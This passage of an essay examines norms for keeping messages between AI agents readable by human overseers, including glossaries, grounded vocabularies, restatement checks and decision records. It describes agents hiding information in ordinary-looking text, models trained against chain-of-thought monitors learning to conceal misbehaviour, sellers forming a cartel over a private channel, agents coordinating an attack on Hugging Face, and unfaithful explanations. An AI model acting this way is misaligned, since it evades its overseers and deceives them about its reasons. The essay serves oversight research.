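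Critch and Krueger suggested training machines to stay close to human language, as the Facebook researchers did with their bargaining bots. They also suggested having a person occasionally read a message and penalise the agents heavily if it made no sense. A program built to follow human dialogue could give more frequent feedback.

The bakery example shows how large an occasional penalty has to be. The private code scored 0.93 and plain English 0.87, a difference of 0.06 per message. If a person reads a share q of the messages and deducts P for each unreadable one, the average deduction is q × P, and plain English scores higher only if this exceeds 0.06. A person who reads one message in 1,000 would have to deduct more than 60, when a perfect delivery scores 1. Agents would also rarely incur the penalty. If the person picks messages at random at that rate, there is a 37 per cent chance that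 they read none of 1,000 consecutive coded messages.

Automatic feedback solves this problem, but Critch and Krueger warned that agents trained to satisfy readers may learn to write messages that please those readers without informing them, or that hide information in ordinary-looking text. The buying agent could open every message with "All on track for Friday", and a reader asked to rate its clarity would give it full marks. It is safer to ask the reader how many sacks are coming and score the answer.

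Developers can also ask language models to use plain language. GPT-4o almost always complied in Carmeli and colleagues' picture game once it could use two words, and Mou and colleagues' agents kept to English even when rules forced them to be brief. Anthropic's prompting guide calls for full sentences only in the final summary. This helps the person who receives the summary more than an investigator who needs the working notes. These examples don't show that a team short of time would keep following such an instruction for weeks, and time pressure helped move the GlossoGen agents away from English.

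Following the norm adds little expense or time. If 1,000 messages take 40 tokens each instead of 5, the agents write 35,000 extra tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens written, these cost 35 cents. At 50 tokens a second, they take about 12 minutes in total to write.

Rereading messages can cost much more than writing them. If all the messages stay in one conversation and a model rereads the earlier ones before it writes each new one, it processes about 17.5 million extra tokens. At $1 per million tokens read, that is $17.50, or 50 times the cost of writing them. Developers can reduce this by summarising old messages or by storing the model's internal state so that it doesn't reprocess them. Shorter messages in plain English also help. If each message is 10 tokens long, like "40 sacks Fri, before 3", the extra reading costs $2.50.

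Even the full $17.85 would buy only about 18 minutes of an investigator's time at $60 an hour. But the developer pays it on every run, while the savings go to whoever investigates the few runs that go wrong. Critch and Krueger saw a similar conflict in automated business, where companies and governments will have to give up some of the profit or accept less control unless someone finds a cheap way for machines to report on their transactions. They therefore wanted research to make close oversight cheaper.

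### Fixed message formats

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, dates from the early 1990s. FIPA-ACL, a later standard, came from a consortium called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both build on the philosophical theory of speech acts, which holds that people do things by speaking, such as asking or promising. Each message carries a label for the act it performs. The agents also share an ontology, which in computing means an agreed account of the kinds of things they deal with and how these relate.

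A simplified KQML message from the bakery might contain the following fields.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Act | ask-one (a request for one answer) |
| Sender | buying agent |
| Receiver | scheduling agent |
| Ontology | flour deliveries |
| Content | Q7 |

From the format, the baker can tell who asked whom a question and its broad topic, which is more than "Q7" alone would show, but not what the question was. KQML and FIPA-ACL standardise the acts but leave the content to each system, so a program that checked only the format would accept this message.

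Newer standards leave even more of the interpretation to the agents. In 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent, an open protocol whose messages can carry free text, files or structured data. That December, the standards body Ecma International published five standards and a technical report for its Natural Language Interaction Protocol. Agents using this protocol don't need a common ontology, because each one uses a language model to translate incoming text or images into its own. This makes it easier to connect agents from different companies and to update one without updating the others, but two agents can receive the same valid message and translate it differently.

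*Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives an example in which one agent writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and another answers "Confirmed", but they are working in different time zones. Each makes a valid calendar entry, and the meeting fails.

A form with a field for the time zone would have prevented this, just as Reid and colleagues' form with a field for the departure airport would have prevented the wrong flight. But somebody has to think of the field beforehand. İnan and colleagues argue that message formats which try to settle everything in advance take a lot of resources and fail in situations their designers didn't foresee, and they would rather have agents ask when something is unclear. A form works well for flour orders, which are much the same every week, but poorly for an investigation into why an order went missing, where asking is the better approach.

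Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, describes a trade-off between small and large vocabularies. A small one can give each word a precise meaning, as in military signalling, but it can't express much, and the receiver has to know the same version of the vocabulary. A large one lets agents explain themselves, though they may have to talk for a while before they mean the same things by their words.

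A form protects an outside reader best when its fields accept only values from a published list. If a field accepts only days of the week, no agent can enter "Q7" in it. But agents could not use such a form to report that the yard is flooded, so most forms would need a box for notes, where private wording could develop. Agents could also give a permitted value a private meaning, for instance by choosing 10:30 instead of 10:45 to signal a higher price.

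### A shared glossary

Under a glossary norm, agents may coin a term only if they record what it means. One candidate for an entry is "cold read", the Emergence World agents' term for an independent check. In ordinary English, an actor does a cold read by performing a script without preparation, so an outsider who guessed at the agents' meaning could easily go wrong. An invented glossary entry might read:

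- **Term:** cold read
- **Meaning:** a check of a disputed claim by an agent that took no part in the dispute and hasn't read the arguments
- **What follows:** both sides accept the result
- **Example:** a third agent recounts the sacks without knowing either earlier count
- **Doesn't include:** a second opinion from an agent that has already taken a side

The line about what follows is needed because agents can turn familiar words into instructions. According to Baronchelli, terms such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" acquired practical force on the message board in the Hugging Face incident. A reader can't tell from the dictionary meaning of "hold" who has to stop work or who can let them start again.

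A glossary preserves most of the token savings from jargon. If "cold read" takes 2 tokens and the full explanation takes 15, using the term 1,472 times, as those agents did, saves about 19,000 tokens, while its glossary entry takes perhaps 100. Loading the glossary takes more tokens than writing it. With 200 entries of that length, each agent would have to read 20,000 tokens at the start of every session, unless it looked up terms only when needed.

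Most coined terms don't deserve an entry. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026) follows coined names through about 2.56 million messages. Nearly 45,000 agents or accounts wrote them, on a public social network, in 40 simple grid worlds and in eight simulated towns. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared. Adoption was highest near the agent that coined the name. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names were adopted more often.

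*Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* tells a similar story on a small scale.

In that 2026 study, five agents coined words for five unfamiliar images over 200 rounds. They produced many words at first and agreed on none. Some words soon disappeared, while others lasted and gradually replaced competing words. Two of the agents had their first success only in round 35.

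A practical rule, therefore, is for an agent to explain a new term in the message where it first appears, and to add it to the glossary once, say, three other agents have used it. The count has to be automatic, because Baronchelli found that some names, mostly for tools and proposals, spread across a town within hours. A supervisor could also watch how fast new terms appear, as a warning sign. A burst of new names followed when agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, but a single case can't show how reliable this sign would be.

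For teams that review their work together, as the GlossoGen agents did in their postmortems, the review is a convenient time to write glossary entries. Each team would need its own glossary, since Baronchelli also found that separate populations settle on different conventions.

The rule is hard to enforce. A spelling checker would catch "zorp" but not "cold read", which consists of two common words. Definitions also go out of date. The agents might begin to call any second opinion a cold read, and a supervisor who relied on the old entry would wrongly believe that somebody had checked a claim independently. If two agents use "Thursday is fine" to mean that the price has gone up, they haven't coined a term, so the rule wouldn't cover the phrase. Some new words for machine concepts may also have no short definition in plain English.

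A glossary also helps agents with any task, including harmful ones. In Baronchelli's account, the conventions on the message board helped the agents organise the attack on Hugging Face, though they didn't cause it. Clear definitions would have made the plan easier for an investigator to read, but perhaps also easier for the agents to carry out.

If agents have kept no glossary, researchers can try to build one afterwards. *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2026) takes this approach to languages that arise between agents. Such a phrasebook doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation, but the supervisor gets it only after the language has formed.

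### Words tied to measurements

An agent writes a glossary entry separately from using the word, so the entry can be wrong. In a grounded vocabulary, the agent consults the definition when it chooses or interprets a word.

In a 2026 study in a computational linguistics journal, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the University of Namur used 37 datasets to test vocabularies that AI agents develop themselves. Zhang (张, 2026) reports in *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系*, written for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the data included the chemistry of wines, NASA's measurements of planets around other stars, and pictures of birds and faces. The agents started without words or a code and developed a shared vocabulary by trial and error. Because each word's concept is connected to sensor data, people can analyse what the word refers to.

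An earlier paper from the same universities sets out a method of this kind in detail. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, had populations of ten agents play a naming game:

1. A program picks two agents and shows them between three and ten objects. Only the speaker knows which one is the target.
2. The speaker chooses the word that best separates the target from the other objects, also taking into account how well the word has worked before. If no word separates them, it invents one.
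3. The listener points to the object that fits the word best, or signals that it doesn't know the word.
4. If the listener failed, the speaker points to the target. Both agents then adjust their scores for the word and what it means to them.

For each sensor, an agent stores three numbers with a word. These are a typical value μ, a spread σ, and a weight w for how much that sensor matters to the word. The agent calculates how well an object with readings x fits the word as follows, with the weights scaled to add up to 1:

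fit = Σ w × e^(−|x − μ| ÷ σ)

Suppose a mill's agents measure moisture and temperature on a scale from 0 to 1 and have invented the word "bolima". The word has a typical value of 0.8, a spread of 0.1 and a weight of 0.9 for moisture, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 for temperature. A sack with moisture 0.8 and temperature 0.7 has a fit of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.135 ≈ 0.91. A sack with moisture 0.6 and temperature 0.5 has a fit of 0.9 × 0.135 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.22. The listener picks the first sack, and a person can see from the weights that "bolima" means roughly "damp".

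This works because people know what moisture is. Botoko Ekila and colleagues also tested the method on 284,807 credit card transactions, each described by 28 numbers from a principal component analysis, a technique that combines the original measurements into new ones. A word might then mean "high on the seventh component". An observer could trace the word exactly to the data and still not know what sort of payment it described.

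Agents can also attach different meanings to the same word. Each agent builds its own table from its own sensors, and the method is designed to keep working when sensors are noisy, badly calibrated or broken. That is useful for a team of robots, but an observer who has read one agent's table can't assume that its partner's is the same. A partner whose moisture sensor has failed may recognise "bolima" by temperature, because damp sacks happen to be cooler. The two agents would agree until they came across a damp sack that was warm, such as one stored beside the oven.

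Grounding is well supported as a way for machines to develop words that people can trace. Testing with human readers would still be needed to show how quickly and accurately they can use the tables. The norm would also be hard to extend to most of what language-model agents discuss, because no sensor measures whether a price is final or a check was independent, and a language model doesn't store its concepts in a table that a supervisor can open.

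### A person among the partners

Another way to keep a language usable for people is to have agents develop it with people. Critch and Krueger thought that methods for learning to coordinate might be considerably safer in the long run if they let a human take the place of one of the agents, rather than excluding people. They added that the methods of 2020 weren't well suited to including people in this way.

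*Shaping Shared Languages* reports an experiment with fifteen pairs of people and fifteen pairs in which a person played with Llama 3 70B. It compares them with fifteen pairs of models from the earlier experiment by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. All the pairs started with the same sort of nonsense words for coloured shapes, then played four rounds in which one partner named a shape and the other had to pick it out of four.

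Pairs of people improved from 52 per cent correct in the first round to 80 per cent in the last. Mixed pairs reached only 66 per cent, less than either of the other groups, though well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers think the mixed pairs might have caught up with more practice.

Pairs of one person and one model produced labels more like those of two people than those of two models. On average, 62 per cent of the labels were distinct when two models played, compared with 84 per cent when two people did, and the models' labels were longer. With a person in the pair, the labels became shorter and more varied. The people seem to have had stronger preferences, and the model adapted to them through the examples in its prompt.

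The experiment supports the norm, but every person in it was a partner who could influence the words and learn from mistakes. An outside observer may understand less, as Schober and Clark's overhearers did. The experiment would be more direct evidence about supervision if someone who had only read the exchanges had then tried to pick out the shapes.

The norm also takes a lot of human time. Each session took about 70 minutes, including the time people needed to learn the words, and contained 120 naming tasks. Even if a person could handle 120 messages an hour, a team of agents that sent 10,000 messages a day would need 83 hours of human attention each day. A person could therefore join only some of the conversations.

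Agents could then develop two ways of writing, one for people and one for each other. Claude Mythos 5 already tends to return to normal wording just before it replies to a person. Occasional participation by people would work better if agents couldn't tell which partners were human. The experiment used the reverse disguise. The researchers told all the participants that their partner was a person, and 9 of the 15 who played with the model believed it.

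### Checking that a message survives restatement

Rules for senders can't guarantee that receivers understand. Burgess argues that, as a general principle, the receiving agent ultimately determines what effect a message has. İnan and colleagues therefore want partners to signal whether they have understood, ask when they are too unsure of what the other meant, and repair misunderstandings. Information would enter the agents' shared memory only after a partner had accepted it. They also want regulators to examine both what an agent can do and whether it checked its interpretation before acting.

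Those checks protect the partners. Two agents could confirm every detail to each other in a private code, and their supervisor would be no better off. To protect an outside observer, somebody from outside has to take part in the check:

1. A fresh reader, which may be a person or a model without the agents' history, restates a message in plain language without reusing any coined terms.
2. One copy of the partner receives the original message, and another receives the restatement.
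3. The tester compares what the two copies do.

If a copy of the partner given the reader's restatement acts differently from a copy given the original message, the reader missed something that mattered to the partner. If the two act the same, the tester still has to rule out that the partner would have acted that way without any message. Suppose, with invented figures, that two copies given the original act alike 96 per cent of the time, since models vary from run to run. A copy given the restatement acts like one given the original 91 per cent of the time, and a copy given no message does so 60 per cent of the time. The original raises agreement by 36 percentage points and the restatement by 31, so the restatement preserves about 86 per cent of the message's effect.

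Each check requires a reader and at least two extra runs of the partner, so a company would probably test only a sample of messages. If 5 per cent of messages are opaque, a random sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one opaque message. If only 1 per cent are opaque, the chance falls to 39 per cent. The extra runs also have to take place in a simulation so that they don't cause duplicate deliveries to the bakery.

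The choice of reader affects the result. A copy of the agents' own model may understand a code that no person would. A reader trained to make the partner act correctly might learn to write whatever produces the right action, which is the mistake Andreas and colleagues warned translators against. The reader should also be able to ask questions instead of restating the message. A literal reader would restate "Schedule it for 2 PM" as "Put the meeting at two in the afternoon", and both copies of the partner would choose the same wrong time zone.

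The check is a proposal, and it would miss some cases even with a perfect reader. For example, the scheduling agent inferred from the message about the street lamps that the bakery would need less flour. A reader could accurately restate that message as "Council workers fixed the lights in the street yesterday". Given this restatement, the scheduling agent would still send six fewer sacks, so the message would pass, but the baker would not know why the delivery was smaller.

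## Norms for when agents must explain their decisions

Rules on wording can make agents' messages readable, but they don't make agents give reasons for their decisions. The baker, for example, can read every word about the street lamps but still doesn't know why six sacks are missing. Some norms therefore require agents to explain their decisions. Supporters of these norms disagree about how much of the agents' other communication people need to be able to read, and about whether developers should train agents to make it readable.

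### Every message, or only the plan

The strictest norm requires every exchange between agents to be readable. The best argument for it is that nobody knows in advance which message will matter. For example, when o3 first mentioned its contact list in the AI Village, the request looked routine. Being able to read the whole exchange also helps an investigator find where an error entered, and lets a person take over from an agent halfway through a job. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to force a system into manual mode, but that helps little if the reviewers can't tell what the remaining agents are asking for. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching a readable summary to each handoff that states the objective, the sender, the receiver, the delegated task and the relevant context.

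People find long logs difficult even when the wording is plain. In three user studies of multi-agent workflows, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of an agent's actions. Better displays help only partly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites research in which an interface designed for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw an agent's work as a structured workflow scored 82 per cent on questions about its process, more than people who saw a chat. But the workflow helped them little with a CV in which the agent had treated a fictional place as a real European one, because the mistake was in a detail, not the process.

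Eric Drexler would require more explanation of agents' plans and less of their exchanges. His "open agency" model divides work between AI systems with limited roles. Some propose plans, others criticise them, a person chooses one, and agents carry it out in small steps that people can review. According to *The Open Agency Model*, the system routinely discards most of what the proposing models produce, so much of the effort spent reading it would be wasted.

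In a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, Drexler accepted that people may be unable to interpret communication between AI models that are still developing and testing proposals. Even human designers and their software need more than natural language. But a plan has to specify concrete actions, which makes it interpretable at a basic level, and evaluators can favour plans whose explanations survive scrutiny. Drexler's *Role Architectures*, which develops the model, also calls for research on understanding what AI systems read, write and communicate.

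Drexler's approach directs human attention to plans, where it can still change the outcome, but a plan can look harmless even if the conversation that produced it was not. Each seller in Anthropic's pricing experiment could have submitted a reasonable price and justification, even though their private channel contained evidence of a cartel. The approach also requires a pause between planning and acting, and agents that trade electricity by reacting to each other's bids may never submit a plan for review.

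### Leaving reasoning unsupervised

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *An Alien Mind* that if developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model can learn to write acceptable reasoning that has little to do with its answer. If they reward only the outcome, he argues, training gives the model no direct reason to hide unwanted aims in its chain of thought, so a monitor can learn more from reading it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that models trained against such a monitor can learn to hide their misbehaviour from it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that even when developers leave the reasoning unscored, a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to make its reasoning look safe as well.

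OpenAI doesn't show users its models' full chain of thought or score it in training. In an interview published by The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki described this as giving models "some sort of private space". OpenAI hides the full reasoning from users because, once it was part of the product, the company would eventually have to train it to be helpful and harmless. In an October 2025 livestream, quoted in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, OpenAI had spoken of "controlled privacy" and called the approach somewhat fragile. OpenAI's own monitors still read the reasoning, and Pachocki considers it a big advantage that the text is in English by default.

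The LessWrong post *Gradient updates for alignment may not map onto model's reasoning* misdescribes Pachocki's position. It attributes to him a "private latent notation", an internal code that people can't read, and objects to it, but his essay and interview defend unsupervised reasoning in ordinary language. The post's main argument is still a good challenge to Drexler. It says that structure people can read "is itself a coordination mechanism". People cooperate partly by simulating each other's thinking, which requires similar concepts. Agents with their own notation would find it easier to coordinate with each other and harder to coordinate with people.

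In the bakery, a baker who receives only the final plan in English can approve or reject it, but can't easily join the discussion and mention a supplier the agents have overlooked. The post draws on sociolinguistics and game theory rather than experiments with agents, so it gives a reason to expect this problem but doesn't measure how large it is.

Pachocki's rule is also hard to apply to a team of agents. Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because models' reasoning increasingly blends with their communication with people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions. A message from one purchasing agent to another is both a step in the team's reasoning and an act that affects the other agent. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep the content of agents' messages, and any scores from legibility monitors,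 out of the training reward. This would rule out the penalty for unreadable messages that kept the bakery's agents writing in English in the earlier example.

A developer can still ask for plain language in the agents' instructions, leave their messages and reasoning unscored, and require a separate explanation of important decisions. This gives each side most of what it wants, but nothing in training then limits language drift, so someone has to check whether the agents still follow the instruction.

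### A record of the decision

Suppose three purchasing agents choose a bakery's flour supplier. One tracks stock, another compares prices, and the third checks how reliable the mills are. They can talk to each other however they like, but they must file a record before placing the order.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Buy 120 sacks from Hill Mill at £18 each, for delivery on Thursday |
| Reasons | Hill Mill is £1 a sack cheaper than River Mill, and the bakery can cope if the delivery is a day late |
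| Evidence | Both mills' quotes; Monday's stock count, which shows enough flour until Saturday morning; delivery notes, which show Hill Mill late twice in ten deliveries and River Mill never |
| Dissent | The reliability agent preferred River Mill. The other two thought that saving £120 was worth the risk while stocks lasted |

The dissent is the most informative entry because it shows what the decision depended on. Without it, a reader might conclude that the agents always buy the cheapest flour. Each agent should write its own part, since none has the others' full context. The evidence should link directly to the quotes and delivery notes. *HANSEL* (2026) points out that when a tool shows sources and a log of actions separately, users have to find the relevant passage and work out how it relates to the agent's actions.

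### Changing one fact

A good explanation should help a reader predict what the agents would have done in a slightly different situation. A tester might ask which mill the agents would have chosen if the flour had been due to run out on Thursday evening. Judging by the record, they would probably have chosen River Mill, because a late delivery would have left the bakery without flour. The tester then gives the agents the changed stock count and sees which mill they choose. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this kind of test counterfactual simulation.

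In an invented trial, two groups of readers answer the same 40 questions about changed facts, one using the records for several orders and the other using the message logs. Readers of the records get 34 right (85 per cent), and readers of the logs get 22 (55 per cent). Guessing between two mills would yield about 20, so the logs barely helped. If the answers are independent, the 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points. The trial would justify using records but wouldn't precisely measure their advantage.

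Another group should see only the proposals, in case the reasons add nothing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a measure that makes this comparison:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If readers who saw only the proposals got 24 answers right, or 60 per cent, the gain from the full record would be (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. The rest of the record would have removed about 63 per cent of those readers' errors.

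The result depends on which facts the tester changes. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict another model's answers to altered questions, but how much they helped varied a lot with the type of alteration. A fair test of the purchasing agents would include some changes that should affect the order and some that shouldn't, such as a new logo on Hill Mill's quote.

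Hong and Roth also compared step-by-step reasoning with short justifications written after the answer, using two models as readers. The reasoning improved the weaker model's predictions by 30.2 percentage points, and the justifications improved them by 31.5. For the stronger model, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. This is encouraging for decision records because it suggests that a reader doesn't need every step. But the questions were yes-or-no puzzles about general knowledge, and the explanations came from older models such as GPT-4.

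Agents may also choose differently from one run to the next, even when nothing has changed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by collecting 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted a change to the prompt as having an effect if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less, leaving out the cases in between. The same rule would work for the purchasing agents, though running a whole team 30 times costs more than running one model 30 times.

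As a different test, Reid and colleagues propose periodically asking reviewers to reconstruct a completed job, including the reasons, the evidence and the points where someone could have intervened. The company would measure the reviewers' accuracy, speed and confidence, and record which handoffs they missed. Comparing confidence with accuracy would show whether a new format had only made reviewers feel better informed. This test needs the log, because reviewers can't spot a handoff that the record leaves out.

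### Whether the record is only a good story

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how a model reached its decision. A decision record can be clear and sensible without being faithful. Anthropic treats faithfulness as separate from legibility and sees no specific reason why a model's stated reasoning must match its true reasoning. The risk of an unfaithful record is greater when agents write it after they have decided, because a language model can produce plausible reasons for almost any order. For example, the price agent might favour Hill Mill because it comes first in the list of suppliers, but cite the £1 saving as its reason.

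Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations given by 18 models help predict their behaviour. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five predictor models then tried to predict its answer to a similar case, usually with one or two details changed, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 7,000 such cases, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and removed 11 to 37 per cent of their errors. The explanations therefore carried some information about the models' behaviour, though most of the errors remained.

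Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

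Models' explanations of their own answers were more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is a good reason to have the purchasing agents write the record themselves instead of using a separate summariser.

Karvonen and colleagues show how to check a particular explanation. In 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma model misread a short function that picks a random number. An investigating agent suspected that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", were misleading the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. The researchers warn that many of their system's explanations, even compelling ones, are probably partly wrong, so they relied on the measured effects instead. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help another model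 predict those effects.

A tester can check the purchasing record in the same way, by reversing the order of the mills in the supplier list and changing nothing else. If the agents now choose River Mill, the record left out something that affected the choice. An investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost one or two dollars, so a company could afford to check a sample of its records, even if investigating a team of agents cost many times more.

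The tester still has to think of checking the list order, and is unlikely to get the idea from the record. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* argues that models have to reason in writing when a task is difficult enough, so the tester might find the idea in the log or the agents' chains of thought. That is a reason to keep the full log even if hardly anybody reads it, though choosing between two mills may be too easy for this argument to apply.

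Even a record that passes every test might not describe what happened when the agents made the decision. This may not matter to a purchasing manager who only wants to predict what the agents will do next, but the rejected tenant needs to know what happened in her case. Her record has to link to the file the agents used as well as give reasons.

Developers who train agents to write records face Pachocki's problem again. If they reward records that readers find convincing, they may get records that are persuasive rather than accurate. It is safer to reward agents for correctly predicting how their decisions would change if the facts were different, because developers can check those predictions by rerunning the agent with the changed facts. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompts.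 Training models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and more mixed results.

### Who would adopt such norms

Decision records take time to write, read and test, and the firm that pays for them gets only part of the benefit. Suppose records cost a firm £20,000 a year and prevent £50,000 of losses, of which £10,000 would have fallen on the firm and the rest on customers and suppliers. Society gains £30,000 from the records, but the firm loses £10,000 by keeping them. If the law made the firm pay for half of all the losses, the records would save it £25,000, leaving it £5,000 ahead. An insurer could achieve the same result by taking £15,000 off the premium of a firm that keeps records.

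*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) also suggests that insurance and liability could encourage safer practice, but says methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility are still at an early stage. Decision records would help with both, so some firms would have to start keeping them before insurers knew how much to reward the practice. Large customers could speed up adoption by asking for records in their contracts.

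A firm may also hesitate to keep decision records if its rivals can save money by not keeping them. Pachocki wants widely mandated safety bars for the development of powerful AI. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. A mandate for decision records would likewise remove the advantage of not keeping them.

Who could impose such a mandate depends on the setting. A company can require records from all the agents it runs. If agents from several companies meet on a shared platform, its operator could make keeping records a condition of taking part. On the open internet, no central authority can require records, and one side's records cover only that side's reasons. The bakery's agents can document why they accepted £18 a sack, but not why the mill's agent asked for that price.

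### What official guidance asks for

The 2026 guidance recommends both complete logs and selective explanations. Reid and colleagues treat complete logs as the foundation and add readable handoffs and tests of the reviewers. These controls are recommendations for organisations, and the Australian government has not committed to adopting them.

A companion to Casper and Mindermann's report, which came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, sets out ten principles for agents, including legibility and human oversight. To make agents legible, it points to a proposal called the Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, and an indication of whether it complied with policy. The packet is meant to cover each stage of the work, not just the result. A team of agents would also need somewhere to record dissent,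 which the packet doesn't include.

The companion report also describes a coalition of Chinese AI developers that has committed to showing users the full chain of an agent's actions and flagging critical operations as they happen. The flags matter because users can't reasonably watch every step. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have warned of approval fatigue, and requiring a person to review a decision record for every sack of flour would cause it.

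Singapore's framework for AI agents calls for human approval at significant checkpoints and names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. Under a similar rule for records, the bakery's agents could reorder their usual 40 sacks without explanation but would have to file a record before signing a year's contract with a new mill. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to disregard or override a system's output, but only for systems the law classes as high-risk.

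The companion report says that when agents delegate work to each other or operate across organisations, whoever runs the orchestration layer should maintain coherent oversight of the whole chain. It also lists governing multi-agent systems as a pressing unsolved problem. The bakery can make one person responsible for its three purchasing agents. But when one of those agents negotiates directly with the mill's agent, there may be no orchestrator, so the two companies would have to agree on who keeps the record of what their agents decided together.
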